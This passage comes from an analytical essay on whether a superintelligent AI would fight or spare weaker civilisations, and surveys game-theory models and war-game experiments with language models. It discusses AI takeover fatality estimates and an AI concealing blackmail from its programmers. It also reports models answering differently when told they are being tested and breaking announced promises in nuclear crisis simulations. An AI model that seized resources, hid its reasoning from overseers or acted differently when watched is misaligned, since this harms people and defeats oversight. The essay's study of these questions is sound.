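| First player dares | −9, −9 becomes −2, −2 | 5, 1 becomes 5, 3 |
| First player swerves | 1, 5 becomes 3, 5 | 3, 3 becomes 4, 4 |

The players still choose "dare" or "swerve", but these are now only tokens, and both players have committed to what they will do for each pair of choices. The extra value comes from a third action, in which the second player concedes. This gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second would never choose it on its own. If the first player dares and the second swerves, the second concedes and receives a payment of 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. Each new value is half the old one plus 2.5, so the choices compare as they did before, and each player should choose as it would have anyway. Nobody does worse, and even a crash is much less damaging.

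In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments on randomly generated games, payments made such improvements more common and larger. They also found that improvements exist in almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed, if an outsider will take a bet on the result, but the players in two galaxies with no neighbours would have no outsider to bet with.

The sides might still disagree about which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) looks for improvements that each side would choose for its own benefit. By DiGiovanni's account, it gives conditions under which no side ends up worse off than if it had met all the others' demands. That is a low standard, but it would rule out mutual destruction wherever surrender is better than destruction. The conditions include that each side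 can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, and that it doesn't expect to be punished for offering a fallback. DiGiovanni has since written that one of the paper's procedures needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

These methods do less for premise (5) than they seem to. A simulated war still requires both sides to reveal their weapons and the loser to keep its promise. Safe Pareto improvements can help two AIs that make incompatible demands, but only if the AIs have largely solved the problems of hidden information and broken promises. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that the AIs' makers could rule them out too early, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed all the humans, no one could give the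 AI permission to adopt a surrogate goal.

### Limits on a war that has begun

Two sides that fail to avoid a war may still want to limit it. Goldstein represented this choice with the following values for one side:

| | The other fights a limited war | The other fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Limiting the war is better only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies often limit wars without negotiating, by stopping at a line that both can recognise, such as a coast or the first use of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points. Goldstein feared that a war between people and AIs would have few of them. An AI may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for the AI sparing theirs, and its computers may be in the middle of human cities.

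He suggested creating focal points in advance. People could give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, and keep military AIs separate from civilian ones. They could also publish a list matching each human city with a computing centre of equal importance, an idea he adapted from a 1955 proposal by Leo Szilard. Two galaxies already have a border between them, but the AI would not know for millions of years whether the Andromedans had stopped at it.

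Clifton's suggestions concern how people train AIs. If developers select the systems that beat their rivals by the widest margin, they may favour AIs that will accept a loss to inflict a larger one on a rival. Such an AI would be harder to bargain with for the same reason as one that wants the largest possible lead over Andromeda. Clifton also suggested teaching AIs to be cautious about commitments, and advising their human overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to discourage.

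Goldstein also hoped democracy might help, because democracies have almost never fought one another. He suggested admitting AIs as citizens of existing democracies or founding a democratic state for them. This might work for a large population of AIs with different aims, but a single paperclip maximiser would have nobody to outvote it. His proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts seems more promising. But trade would protect people from a maximiser only as long as they could make something it could not make more efficiently with the same matter.

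## Why a stronger AI might spare a weaker civilisation

Bargaining protects a civilisation only in proportion to the harm it can do. If a war would destroy a fifth of the disputed matter, even a side with no hope of winning might keep up to a fifth. If the AI can win without losing or spoiling anything, the weaker side gets nothing.

Humanity might be this weak beside a superintelligence, and so might any young civilisation that cannot yet survive a first strike. Such a civilisation would need protection other than its weapons. The AI might spare it because it makes things the AI wants, or because sparing it takes so few resources that a slight preference is enough. The AI might also fear someone stronger who objects to the killing, or treat its own choice as evidence of how similar agents elsewhere will choose.

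### Trade or theft

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argued that an AI with no concern for people might still do best by leaving them something. In his model, the AI wants zinc for paperclips, people own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. He began with people strong enough to punish theft, then took away their advantages one at a time.

Suppose that buying the zinc is worth 6 to the AI, while stealing it is worth 10 if people don't punish the theft and −5 if they do. The AI will buy if it expects punishment. But people will punish the theft only if they lose less by doing so than by letting it go. If they would lose 8 by letting it go and 3 by punishing it, the threat is believable and the AI buys. If they would lose 12 by punishing it, the AI knows they will do nothing, so it steals. This version of the argument doesn't help a civilisation that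 can't harm the AI.

Thompson next supposed that nobody can punish the AI, but that equally strong AIs rule the neighbouring areas and people can move their zinc production from one area to another. The AI can now steal everything, or it can skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. Let *S* be what it gets in the year it steals everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, after people have left, and *T* what it gets every year by skimming. A gain next year is worth *δ* times as much to the AI as the same gain now, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

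*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI skims as long as *δ* is at least 0.5, meaning it cares at least half as much about next year as about this one. If *δ* is lower, it steals everything.

The same formula applies when a single AI rules everyone and people have nowhere to go. The AI chooses between stealing and taxing, and *s* is low because people who have lost everything have little reason to make more zinc. Thompson expected the AI to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warned against designing AIs to be short-sighted, which other researchers have suggested to make them less inclined to seize power. He thought a patient AI might even limit its own taxes so that people would produce more for it to tax.

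In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by making just enough zinc to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose ignoring people is worth 3 to the AI and the zinc it could buy is worth 6. It will pay if it values a later delivery at least half as much as an immediate one. The model ends when people deliver the zinc, so it doesn't cover whether the AI might then take back its payment.

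Thompson concluded that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But this sets a low standard for a good outcome, because he acknowledged that the ruler in his model could be a slave-owner who would feed, heal and educate people only as far as this increased their output.

### When the AI can do the work itself

Thompson's patient ruler spares people because it would get little zinc without them. Suppose instead that it can seize the mines, replace the miners with machines and get *R* every year from then on. It then prefers taxing only if

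*δ*(*S* − *R*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *R* is 7 and the other numbers stay the same, *δ* would have to be at least 4/3. The AI would then have to value next year's zinc more than this year's, which the model rules out. Whenever the machines produce more than the taxes would bring in, the AI replaces people however patient it is. A more patient AI has even more reason to replace them, because it gives more weight to the extra zinc in later years.

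Thompson answered in a footnote with comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at mining, it might gain by leaving the mining to them and using its processing power for something more valuable, such as designing starships. In a 2024 essay on whether superintelligences would leave the Earth alone, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both, needing 6 hours for 10 hot dogs and 4 hours for 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, its work still falls from 26 hours to 25, and Sylvania's falls from 50 to 45.

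Yudkowsky objected that the comparative advantage argument compares trading with not trading, and assumes both countries will go on existing. It does not show that Freedonia gains more by trading than by taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate. This objection seems decisive against the footnote, because the AI can use comparative advantage to choose which jobs to give people if it keeps them, but not to decide whether to keep them.

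In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) modelled wages in a market where computers can do every kind of work. No wage can stay above the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cited estimates of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a human brain and up to 10<sup>54</sup> for all computers in the long run. Even at the higher figure for the brain, eight billion people would then supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total. Restrepo still expected average wages to be higher than before such AI, because each worker would free some computing for other uses. But his market has no theft, so the model leaves out whether the resources that keep a worker alive could do more without the worker.

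A human body runs on about 100 watts. By Landauer's principle, 100 watts at room temperature is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits per second, or about 35,000 bits for every operation the brain performs, using the higher estimate of its operations per second. So physics seems to allow a machine that does a person's work on much less power, and a mature paperclip AI would probably have built one.

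Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to workers even if everyone obeyed the law. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warned that people might no longer earn enough to live on. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and own AIs, and will spend their gains on things other people make. Its author conceded, though, that comparative advantage guarantees people work but doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that people can remain worth hiring when AI outperforms them, but only if the wages at which they can compete with AI are at least as good as what they could get elsewhere. Owning AIs also protects people only if the AIs respect their ownership.

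A paperclip maximiser is unlikely to pay extra for something because a person made it, since even the buyers in the market experiment that *Creative destruction* (2026) describes did not. Telling them that a person had made a game, or that the person would receive the money, did not raise what they would pay. Games that AI had made without human help did better than games by amateurs and professionals, even when buyers knew who had made them.

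Trade can fail even when each side makes something the other would like. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models two traders who share a fixed stock of money. A trader keeps its money when it makes its own goods, but when it buys from the other, it gets the money back only once the other buys something from it. Even if both spend everything on each other's goods, each holds only half the money on average. A purchase therefore has to give a trader at least twice as much value per dollar as its own production. If an AI reasoned like this, it would not buy human products that were only slightly better than its own.

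Thompson also considered an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggested that people could offer it something to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find something to offer. But a stronger reason would not give them more to offer, so such a deal is possible only if the AI wants very little in return.

### How little the AI would lose

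In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who had helped to build the mathematical model of why agents gather resources, argued that an AI completely indifferent to people could use the Earth's matter and energy as well as the far larger amounts in the rest of the solar system. It would take the Earth's living things apart if it got more energy from them than it used in the process. Even if it never touched the Earth, people would freeze when it enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere. People might also build a second superintelligence that could threaten the first, and Soares thought it would be easier for the AI to take them apart than to watch them closely enough to prevent this.

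Yudkowsky made a similar argument with figures. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion, would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that does not give him a reason to do it. A paperclip maximiser would not give up the sunlight either, because it would make slightly fewer paperclips and get nothing in exchange.

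The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied under Soares's post that people should at least estimate how much an AI would lose by sparing humanity. He guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by saving time. An AI that builds industry as fast as possible will ruin the climate, while one that keeps the Earth habitable might finish about a month later. If each year of delay loses the AI one ten-billionth of everything it could ever use, a month loses it less than one hundred-billionth, or less than one star in a galaxy of 100 billion. Christiano also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against human interference using much less than a trillionth of its resources, which weakens Soares's point about a second superintelligence.

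When the loss is this small, even a very slight preference about people can decide what the AI does. Humanity would willingly spend more than a trillionth of its income, or about $100 a year, on many things, including respect for gods that hardly anyone believes in. Christiano thought that most minds probably have messy preferences too, and that an AI might easily care a little about the civilisation that made it. Another commenter suggested that AIs trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of existing beings, even ones they would never have created.

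Christiano still thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, though not a 99 per cent chance. In a war between AIs, a few days' head start could decide which side gets most of the universe, so the AIs might not slow down to protect people. An AI that was not yet very powerful might kill people to make sure of winning, or to carry out a threat. An AI might also be impatient, want the Earth in particular, or dislike people. He thought each of these was more likely than an AI killing everyone for resources because it did not care about people at all.

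Soares did not expect long wars over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. He found it fairly likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling people, but thought it might then replace them with an improved imitation. He compared this with people who set out to preserve nature and end up altering wild animals so they no longer suffer. He stressed that his post was only about a truly indifferent AI, so the dispute is mostly about whether the AI will be indifferent, not about what an indifferent AI would do.

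In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimated that a takeover by misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that go badly against their makers' intentions, would kill about half of all people on average. He put the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. He attributed 15 percentage points of this to the side effects of industrial growth, 5 or so to the takeover itself, and 4 to AIs that actively wanted people dead.

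Greenblatt thought it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have some small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He allowed a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be too impatient, be unable to stop racing one another, or never get round to acting on it. Together these figures give a chance of about 70 per cent that a small motive exists and is enough. But one reader thought there was only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AIs would care even a little. Using the middle of that range in place of Greenblatt's 85 per cent reduces the 70 per cent to about 10. Nobody knows how to measure the chance that the AIs would have such a motive, so none of the estimates that depend on it deserves much confidence.

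An AI with only a slight preference for sparing people may also spare them only in a limited way. Greenblatt thought AIs might boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or scan people's brains and run them as computer programs. He guessed that keeping people only as programs might take about a trillionth of the AIs' resources. Preserving the Earth would take more, though probably still less than a billionth.

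An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips would lose little by leaving people their star, only the chance to check its paperclips once more. It would still take the star if it had no concern for people, but even a slight concern would easily outweigh that loss. A pure paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips, so it would need some outside reward or punishment to make sparing people worthwhile.

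### Fear of a cosmic host

The reward or punishment might come from someone the AI has never met. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or people running a computer simulation that contains everything we can see. Bostrom thought such a host likely because one could exist in several independent ways. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, even if none were near us.

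Members of the host might have come to share norms, much as countries have conventions about war. They might all develop similar preferences as they advance, or make agreements with those they meet. They might also predict one another's choices and adjust their own to fit, without communicating.

A host could influence the AI without being able to reach it. For example, a distant civilisation might make some paperclips in its own galaxy only if it predicts that AIs elsewhere will obey its norms. If the paperclip AI values paperclips wherever they exist, it then has a selfish reason to obey. It might also have reason to obey because it could meet members of the host later, or already be living in their simulation. Christiano suggested that humans who survived elsewhere could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, then reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had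 really won might not be able to tell that it wasn't in such a simulation.

Bostrom thought there were also moral reasons to follow such norms. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it. But he accepted that moral reasons could make an AI comply only if it had moral motives, so only the prudential reasons count for the paperclip AI.

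These reasons do not have to be strong, because sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources. Suppose it would take one hundred-billionth of them, and the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that someone will reward mercy with a thousandth as much as it owns. The expected reward is then one billionth of what it owns, a hundred times the loss. This resembles Dam's unseen witness, except that a simulator would certainly see what the AI did.

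However, the AI must also consider hosts who would reward ruthlessness. If it thinks equal rewards for mercy and ruthlessness are equally likely, they cancel out. Bostrom suggested that the host would probably want new AIs to be cooperative and to have goals that modest resources can satisfy. But he acknowledged that if most failures to control AI produce the same resource-hungry goal, a host made up of such AIs might welcome another one.

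The host's norms might not protect the weak either. Bostrom listed several ways the host might share out influence, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of available energy. If votes were allocated by energy, a civilisation on one planet would have practically no influence. Bostrom thought newcomers should accept whatever arrangement they found rather than insist on the one they considered fairest.

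The argument also depends on a chain of assumptions:

1. Advanced civilisations are rational in a way that lets others predict them.
2. At least some of them can coordinate over enormous distances.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens far from home.
4. Others have a moral or prudential reason to follow those preferences.
5. An AI can find out what the preferences are.

If each of these five claims has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 3 per cent. That could be more than enough reason for an AI to give up one star. The bigger problem is that even if all five are true, the norms may not cover killing the weak.

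Some links in this argument are also open to doubt. Advanced civilisations might lie dormant, hide or take no interest in what others do, and they may be too far apart to negotiate. They could perhaps check how a neighbour behaved at a shared border, but not how it treated a planet deep inside its own territory. Where one side can impose its will with almost no effort or risk, the result is domination, whatever the sides call it. An AI may be unable to learn by reasoning alone whether a host exists, let alone what it wants, and it cannot find out from tests of how today's language models respond to the idea.

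### Cooperation without contact

The last ground for restraint needs neither punishment nor a message. Suppose the AI faces a prisoner's dilemma against an agent that thinks almost exactly as it does. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The AI cannot influence the other agent, but whatever line of reasoning it follows, the other will probably follow too. If *r* is the probability that they choose alike, the AI can expect 3*r* if it cooperates and

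*r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r*

if it betrays. Cooperating is better if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

This argument depends on treating the AI's choice as evidence of what the other agent will do. Some philosophers think an agent should consider only what its choice will cause. They would say the AI should betray the other agent, because it gains more by doing so whatever the other agent has chosen.

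The reasoning extends to agents that will never meet. A large enough universe probably contains many agents that decide much as the AI does but want different things, and some of them may want weak civilisations to survive. The paperclip AI could spare humanity as a favour to these agents, and take its own choice as evidence that they are doing favours for agents like itself, such as making some paperclips. Researchers call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

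Suppose the AI loses one unit by sparing people, and a million distant agents could each do it a favour worth one unit. If its choice to cooperate raises the probability that each of them cooperates by 0.1 percentage points, it expects to gain 1,000 units from their favours. This works only if the AI cares about paperclips it will never see. An AI that wanted paperclips only in the Milky Way would gain nothing from a favour in a distant galaxy.

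One objection is that few agents may be similar enough to the AI. If its choice raises each of the million agents' chance of cooperating by only one in ten million, it expects to gain a tenth of a unit, so it should take the star. Minds that began on different planets or were trained by different companies may not reason alike about such questions. Soares wrote that the idea had seemed like nonsense whenever he looked at it closely, though he had not yet set out why. Christiano thought such arguments were quite strong when very few resources were at stake.

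A more serious objection is that the weak have nothing to offer in return. Similar powerful agents could all follow the rule "do favours for the strong and ignore the weak". They would still get every benefit of cooperating with one another, while humanity would get nothing. People would be safe only if powerful agents elsewhere happened to want them alive.

The reader who disagreed with Greenblatt doubted that there would be enough such agents. If humanity loses control of AI here, it probably also loses it in most other places where its history has gone almost the same way, so the surviving humans would have very little to bargain with. Aliens might be kind in general but not mind losing these particular people if they could have a trillion happy beings somewhere else instead. Greenblatt argues that sparing people takes so few resources that even a tiny fraction of such agents could compensate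 the AI with a reasonable share of what they had. This seems right if such agents exist and the AI takes them into account, but both are guesses.

The AI might also spare humanity because it hopes to be spared itself. If it could one day meet a much stronger agent that reasons as it does, sparing humanity would be evidence that the stronger agent will spare it. But this supports only a small concession. The AI would be giving up a planet or a star in the hope of keeping a galaxy, and a stronger agent that reasoned the same way might leave it a star and take the rest.

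An AI that reasons about distant superintelligences may also become more dangerous to the people who built it. To predict a hostile superintelligence accurately, it might have to simulate one, and the simulated mind might find a way to take control. The AI might also be open to blackmail. For example, if it predicts that a distant paperclip maximiser will do something terrible unless the AI adopts making paperclips as its own goal, it might give in without telling its programmers. It might decide that it is probably in a simulation and try to please whoever is running it. If it models an alien civilisation in enough detail, the simulated inhabitants might be able to suffer.

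It may therefore be safest for the builders of an early AI to design it not to think about distant minds, since they are unlikely to give it a task that requires this. Distant minds could not blackmail such an AI, but a cosmic host or a distant friend of humanity also could not give it a reason to spare anyone. This is probably a good trade while people can still choose what their AI thinks about, because they do not yet depend on its mercy.

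## What simulations and tests of AI models show

Researchers can put today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, into simulated conflicts and record what they choose. Companies train these models on human writing and then on human judgments of their answers. The models therefore bring a mixture of habits to any conflict, rather than a single aim, and some of those habits probably come from books about war. The tests can show how such models reason about an enemy and which situations make them more likely to attack, but they can't show what a superintelligence would do.

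The answers also depend on whether the models are told they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7. Adding an opening sentence that described the question as a test of the models' alignment with human values reduced the average to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

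The sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' ratings. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12, mostly because the effect of the chance of success shrank rather than because the effect of casualties grew. Chupilkin did not conclude that the models were being deceptive, but a peaceful answer in an obvious test is weak evidence of how the same model would answer elsewhere.

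### Language models playing aliens

In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played civilisations with names such as Earth, the Klingons and the Borg. In each round, a civilisation chose one of three world views (militarism, friendly cooperation or concealment) and set a growth multiplier for each of five resources, including military strength and technology. The multipliers could add up to no more than 9, so faster growth in one resource usually meant slower growth in another.

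Cooperating with a neighbour raised the total to 10 but kept the military multiplier below 1.6, whereas mobilising for war allowed it to reach 3.5. A war of annihilation succeeded only if the attacker was at least twice as strong as its target. The winner took half of the target's other resources, but the war exposed the winner to the whole galaxy, weakened its forces and might provoke retaliation.

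These numbers make cooperation very risky. If two civilisations start with equal forces and one cooperates while the other mobilises, the one that mobilises can be about 2.2 times as strong (3.5/1.6) after a single round. That is enough to annihilate the cooperator, which knows only how strong its neighbour was in the previous round. The rules therefore produce a small version of Liu's "technological explosion".

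Militarist civilisations almost always attacked weaker ones, largely because of their instructions. Xue and colleagues told them that they lived in a dark forest and must strike first or die, and they describe the attacks on weaker civilisations as "hard-coded". A second AI agent also checked each decision against the chosen world view and could reject it, so a militarist that held back might have had to answer again. Xue and colleagues still took the attacks as support for Hawking's warning about contact with aliens. The isolationists' behaviour is a little more informative. They were told to stay hidden, but some watched their neighbours for a while and then made friendly approaches to those that seemed safe.

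Delays in communication led the militarists to prepare for war before attacking civilisations of equal or greater strength, though they still attacked weaker ones directly. The preparation gave the intended victim time to arm or find allies, but a victim that stayed peaceful would fall further behind. The delay changed 62 per cent of the militarists' actions towards other civilisations with GPT-4 and 37 per cent with GPT-3.5.

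Some of the play was poor. In one published log, a militarist civilisation noted that its military strength had fallen to zero and declared war on Earth, saying this would help it rebuild. Strength in this simulation grows by multiplication, so it cannot grow from zero. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because later researchers have used much stronger models, mostly in simulated crises between countries.

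### Whether models defer to a cosmic host

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a project from March 2026, tested whether models would defer to Bostrom's cosmic host. Language models played six delegates, one speaking for the host and the others for schools of ethics such as Kant's. The delegates amended a 37-clause constitution for a superintelligence, and a model combined their amendments into versions that assumed either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance that the host exists.

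Models from several companies then answered 30 dilemmas, with and without a constitution in the prompt. Each dilemma offered one answer that put human welfare first, one that reduced suffering and one that followed cosmic norms. Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18 per cent of the time without a constitution, 35 per cent with the 90 per cent version and about 3 per cent with the 10 per cent version. With the 90 per cent version, Claude Opus 4.6's share of cosmic answers rose only from 7 to 10 per cent, and GPT-5.1 chose the cosmic answer less often than it did without a constitution.

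Most models kept their earlier leanings. Claude models tended to favour human welfare, and GPT models the reduction of suffering. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the 90 per cent version, its share of human-centred answers fell by 18 percentage points, but 15 of those points moved to answers that favoured reducing suffering. Almost every model outside the Gemini family ranked the cosmic answer last. In a long debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be more sympathetic to the host had practically given up by the 24th turn.

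Another version of the constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare. It kept only the advice to choose policies that would work well if similar agents everywhere adopted them, which is close to the reasoning behind evidential cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro's cosmic answers rose by 25 points with this version, more than with the version that mentioned the host. This suggests that Gemini was responding to the reasoning and not just to the mention of aliens. But the shorter version also left out a rule giving absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and that rule had moved several models away from the cosmic answer in at least one dilemma.

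The samples are small. Most of the tests ran three times, so each percentage comes from about 90 answers, and the rise for Claude Opus 4.6 is about three answers. The project's author also warned that language models had written the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction and myth, and that a constitution in a prompt may have less effect than training.

### Nuclear crises

In the crisis simulations, models face an opponent that can hurt them. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, but did not have to act on them.

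In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached a tactical nuclear strike or a higher step on the scale. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule that simulated accidents raised its choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly.

This is partly due to the rules of the games. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between them, and the other side lost the same amount. A side that conceded therefore lost territory and got nothing in return. No settlement could leave both sides better off than fighting, so the bargaining range that Fearon's argument depends on did not exist. The games show how models behave when premise (4) is true, but they are not evidence that it is true.

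The models' promises were a poor guide to their actions. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At the higher levels of escalation, it went further than announced 60 to 70 per cent of the time. In one game GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a series of nuclear strikes on the 19th, just after Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. This matters for premise (5), because a record of keeping small promises may not help the AI much in predicting whether the Andromedans would keep a large one.

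*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less use of nuclear weapons when eight models answered single multiple-choice questions about 76 crisis scenarios. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but each used them in less than 2 per cent.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be

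1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup> ≈ 47 per cent.

Payne's 95 per cent also counts threats against cities, because they rank above a tactical strike on his scale. The contest for territory and the more extreme scenarios may explain much of the remaining difference.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. With this much variation, 21 games are too few to establish how any one model behaves, and Payne acknowledged that his sample was small.

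A further check suggests the models might make more deals if they could propose them. Jensen and colleagues repeated a few questions and let the models write their own answers. On arms control, the original choices were to cooperate or not. In 14 of 24 answers, the models rejected both and proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

### What makes models more willing to attack

Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested which features of a conflict matter by changing one at a time across 320 very simple games. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. A single round is a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking is the betrayal. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) played 20 games of each version against copies of themselves.

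| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Every version lasted at most ten rounds, so the third version changed only what the players knew. In the last round, neither player has any future peace to protect, so both should attack. If both expect that, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. In theory, the same reasoning applies to a billion rounds, as long as both sides know which is the last. Rivals in the Milky Way and Andromeda would have no agreed last round, but an AI that expects its neighbour to become impossible to conquer by a certain date faces something like a deadline.

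Nearly all the wars that messages prevented would have begun in the first round, before players could read each other's messages. So the models seem to have held back because they expected to talk, rather than because of anything the other side had said. This is mildly encouraging for civilisations that have to wait millions of years for a reply, though messages prevented only about a third of the wars, and players in these games never risked a whole galaxy by waiting.

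Deadlines had a large effect in Payne's games too, mainly on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and typically escalated no further than a nuclear posture. With one, it won six of eight and typically escalated to threatening cities or beyond. However, Payne's deadlines came with different stories. In one scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would destroy the regime. Payne accepted that he could not fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. Chupilkin's games are better evidence on this point because the known ending was the only change.

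Different models were aggressive in the two experiments. Sonnet was the most peaceful in Chupilkin's games and never attacked in the basic version, while GPT-5 went to war in 96 per cent of its games across all versions. In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude Sonnet 4 won every match against another model by escalating, and GPT-5.2 held back. Differences between the model versions might explain this, but it seems more likely that neither experiment measured a fixed trait of the models.

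The wording of a prompt can raise or lower escalation. In a game about sovereignty over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion. Mistral Large 3 escalated in 21 per cent of rounds, up from 5 per cent. Appeals to law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. In the nuclear questions, Jensen and colleagues added a warning that the state's survival was at stake and a suggestion of a nuclear strike. These additions clearly raised the rate of nuclear threats and strikes for only three of the eight models, and by at most about 8 percentage points.

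The language a model reasons in may also affect its decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, the paper found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

These experiments do not yet show how much hidden information contributes to conflict. In Payne's games, accidents were secret, so an opponent could not tell a mistake from an attack, and some models used the confusion to look more dangerous than they were. But Payne ran no games without accidents for comparison. In the alien simulation, older information made militarists more cautious towards strong neighbours but did not protect weak ones.

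### Models with a single goal

None of these experiments gave a model an aim like the paperclip AI's. The closest is Payne's scenario about rare minerals, where whoever holds more territory after 15 turns wins all the deposits. This resembles the AI that needs 60 per cent of the disputed matter and has no use for less, because a side that narrowly loses gets nothing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons to win both of its games in this scenario. But the scenario combines a single scored goal with a deadline, so the results can't show which of these led GPT-5.2 to use them.

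GPT-5.2 also pursued aims that the game did not reward. Without a deadline, it wrote that its goal was to recover lost territory while avoiding nuclear war, and it kept holding back even after noticing that its opponents were exploiting this. With a deadline, it still tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Payne suspected that this restraint came from training in which people reward harmless answers, but he could not prove it without access to OpenAI's training methods. GPT-5.2 does not fit premise (1), because it behaved as though something besides winning mattered.

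In a more relevant experiment, researchers would give a model one open-ended aim and a weak neighbour with resources the model could use. They would not mention war, and would measure how much the model took beyond what its task required. They could perhaps adapt *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulated environment for studying how AI agents cooperate when their survival is at risk. If the model left its neighbour alone, the result would still be hard to interpret, because its restraint might come from training that a real maximiser would not have had.
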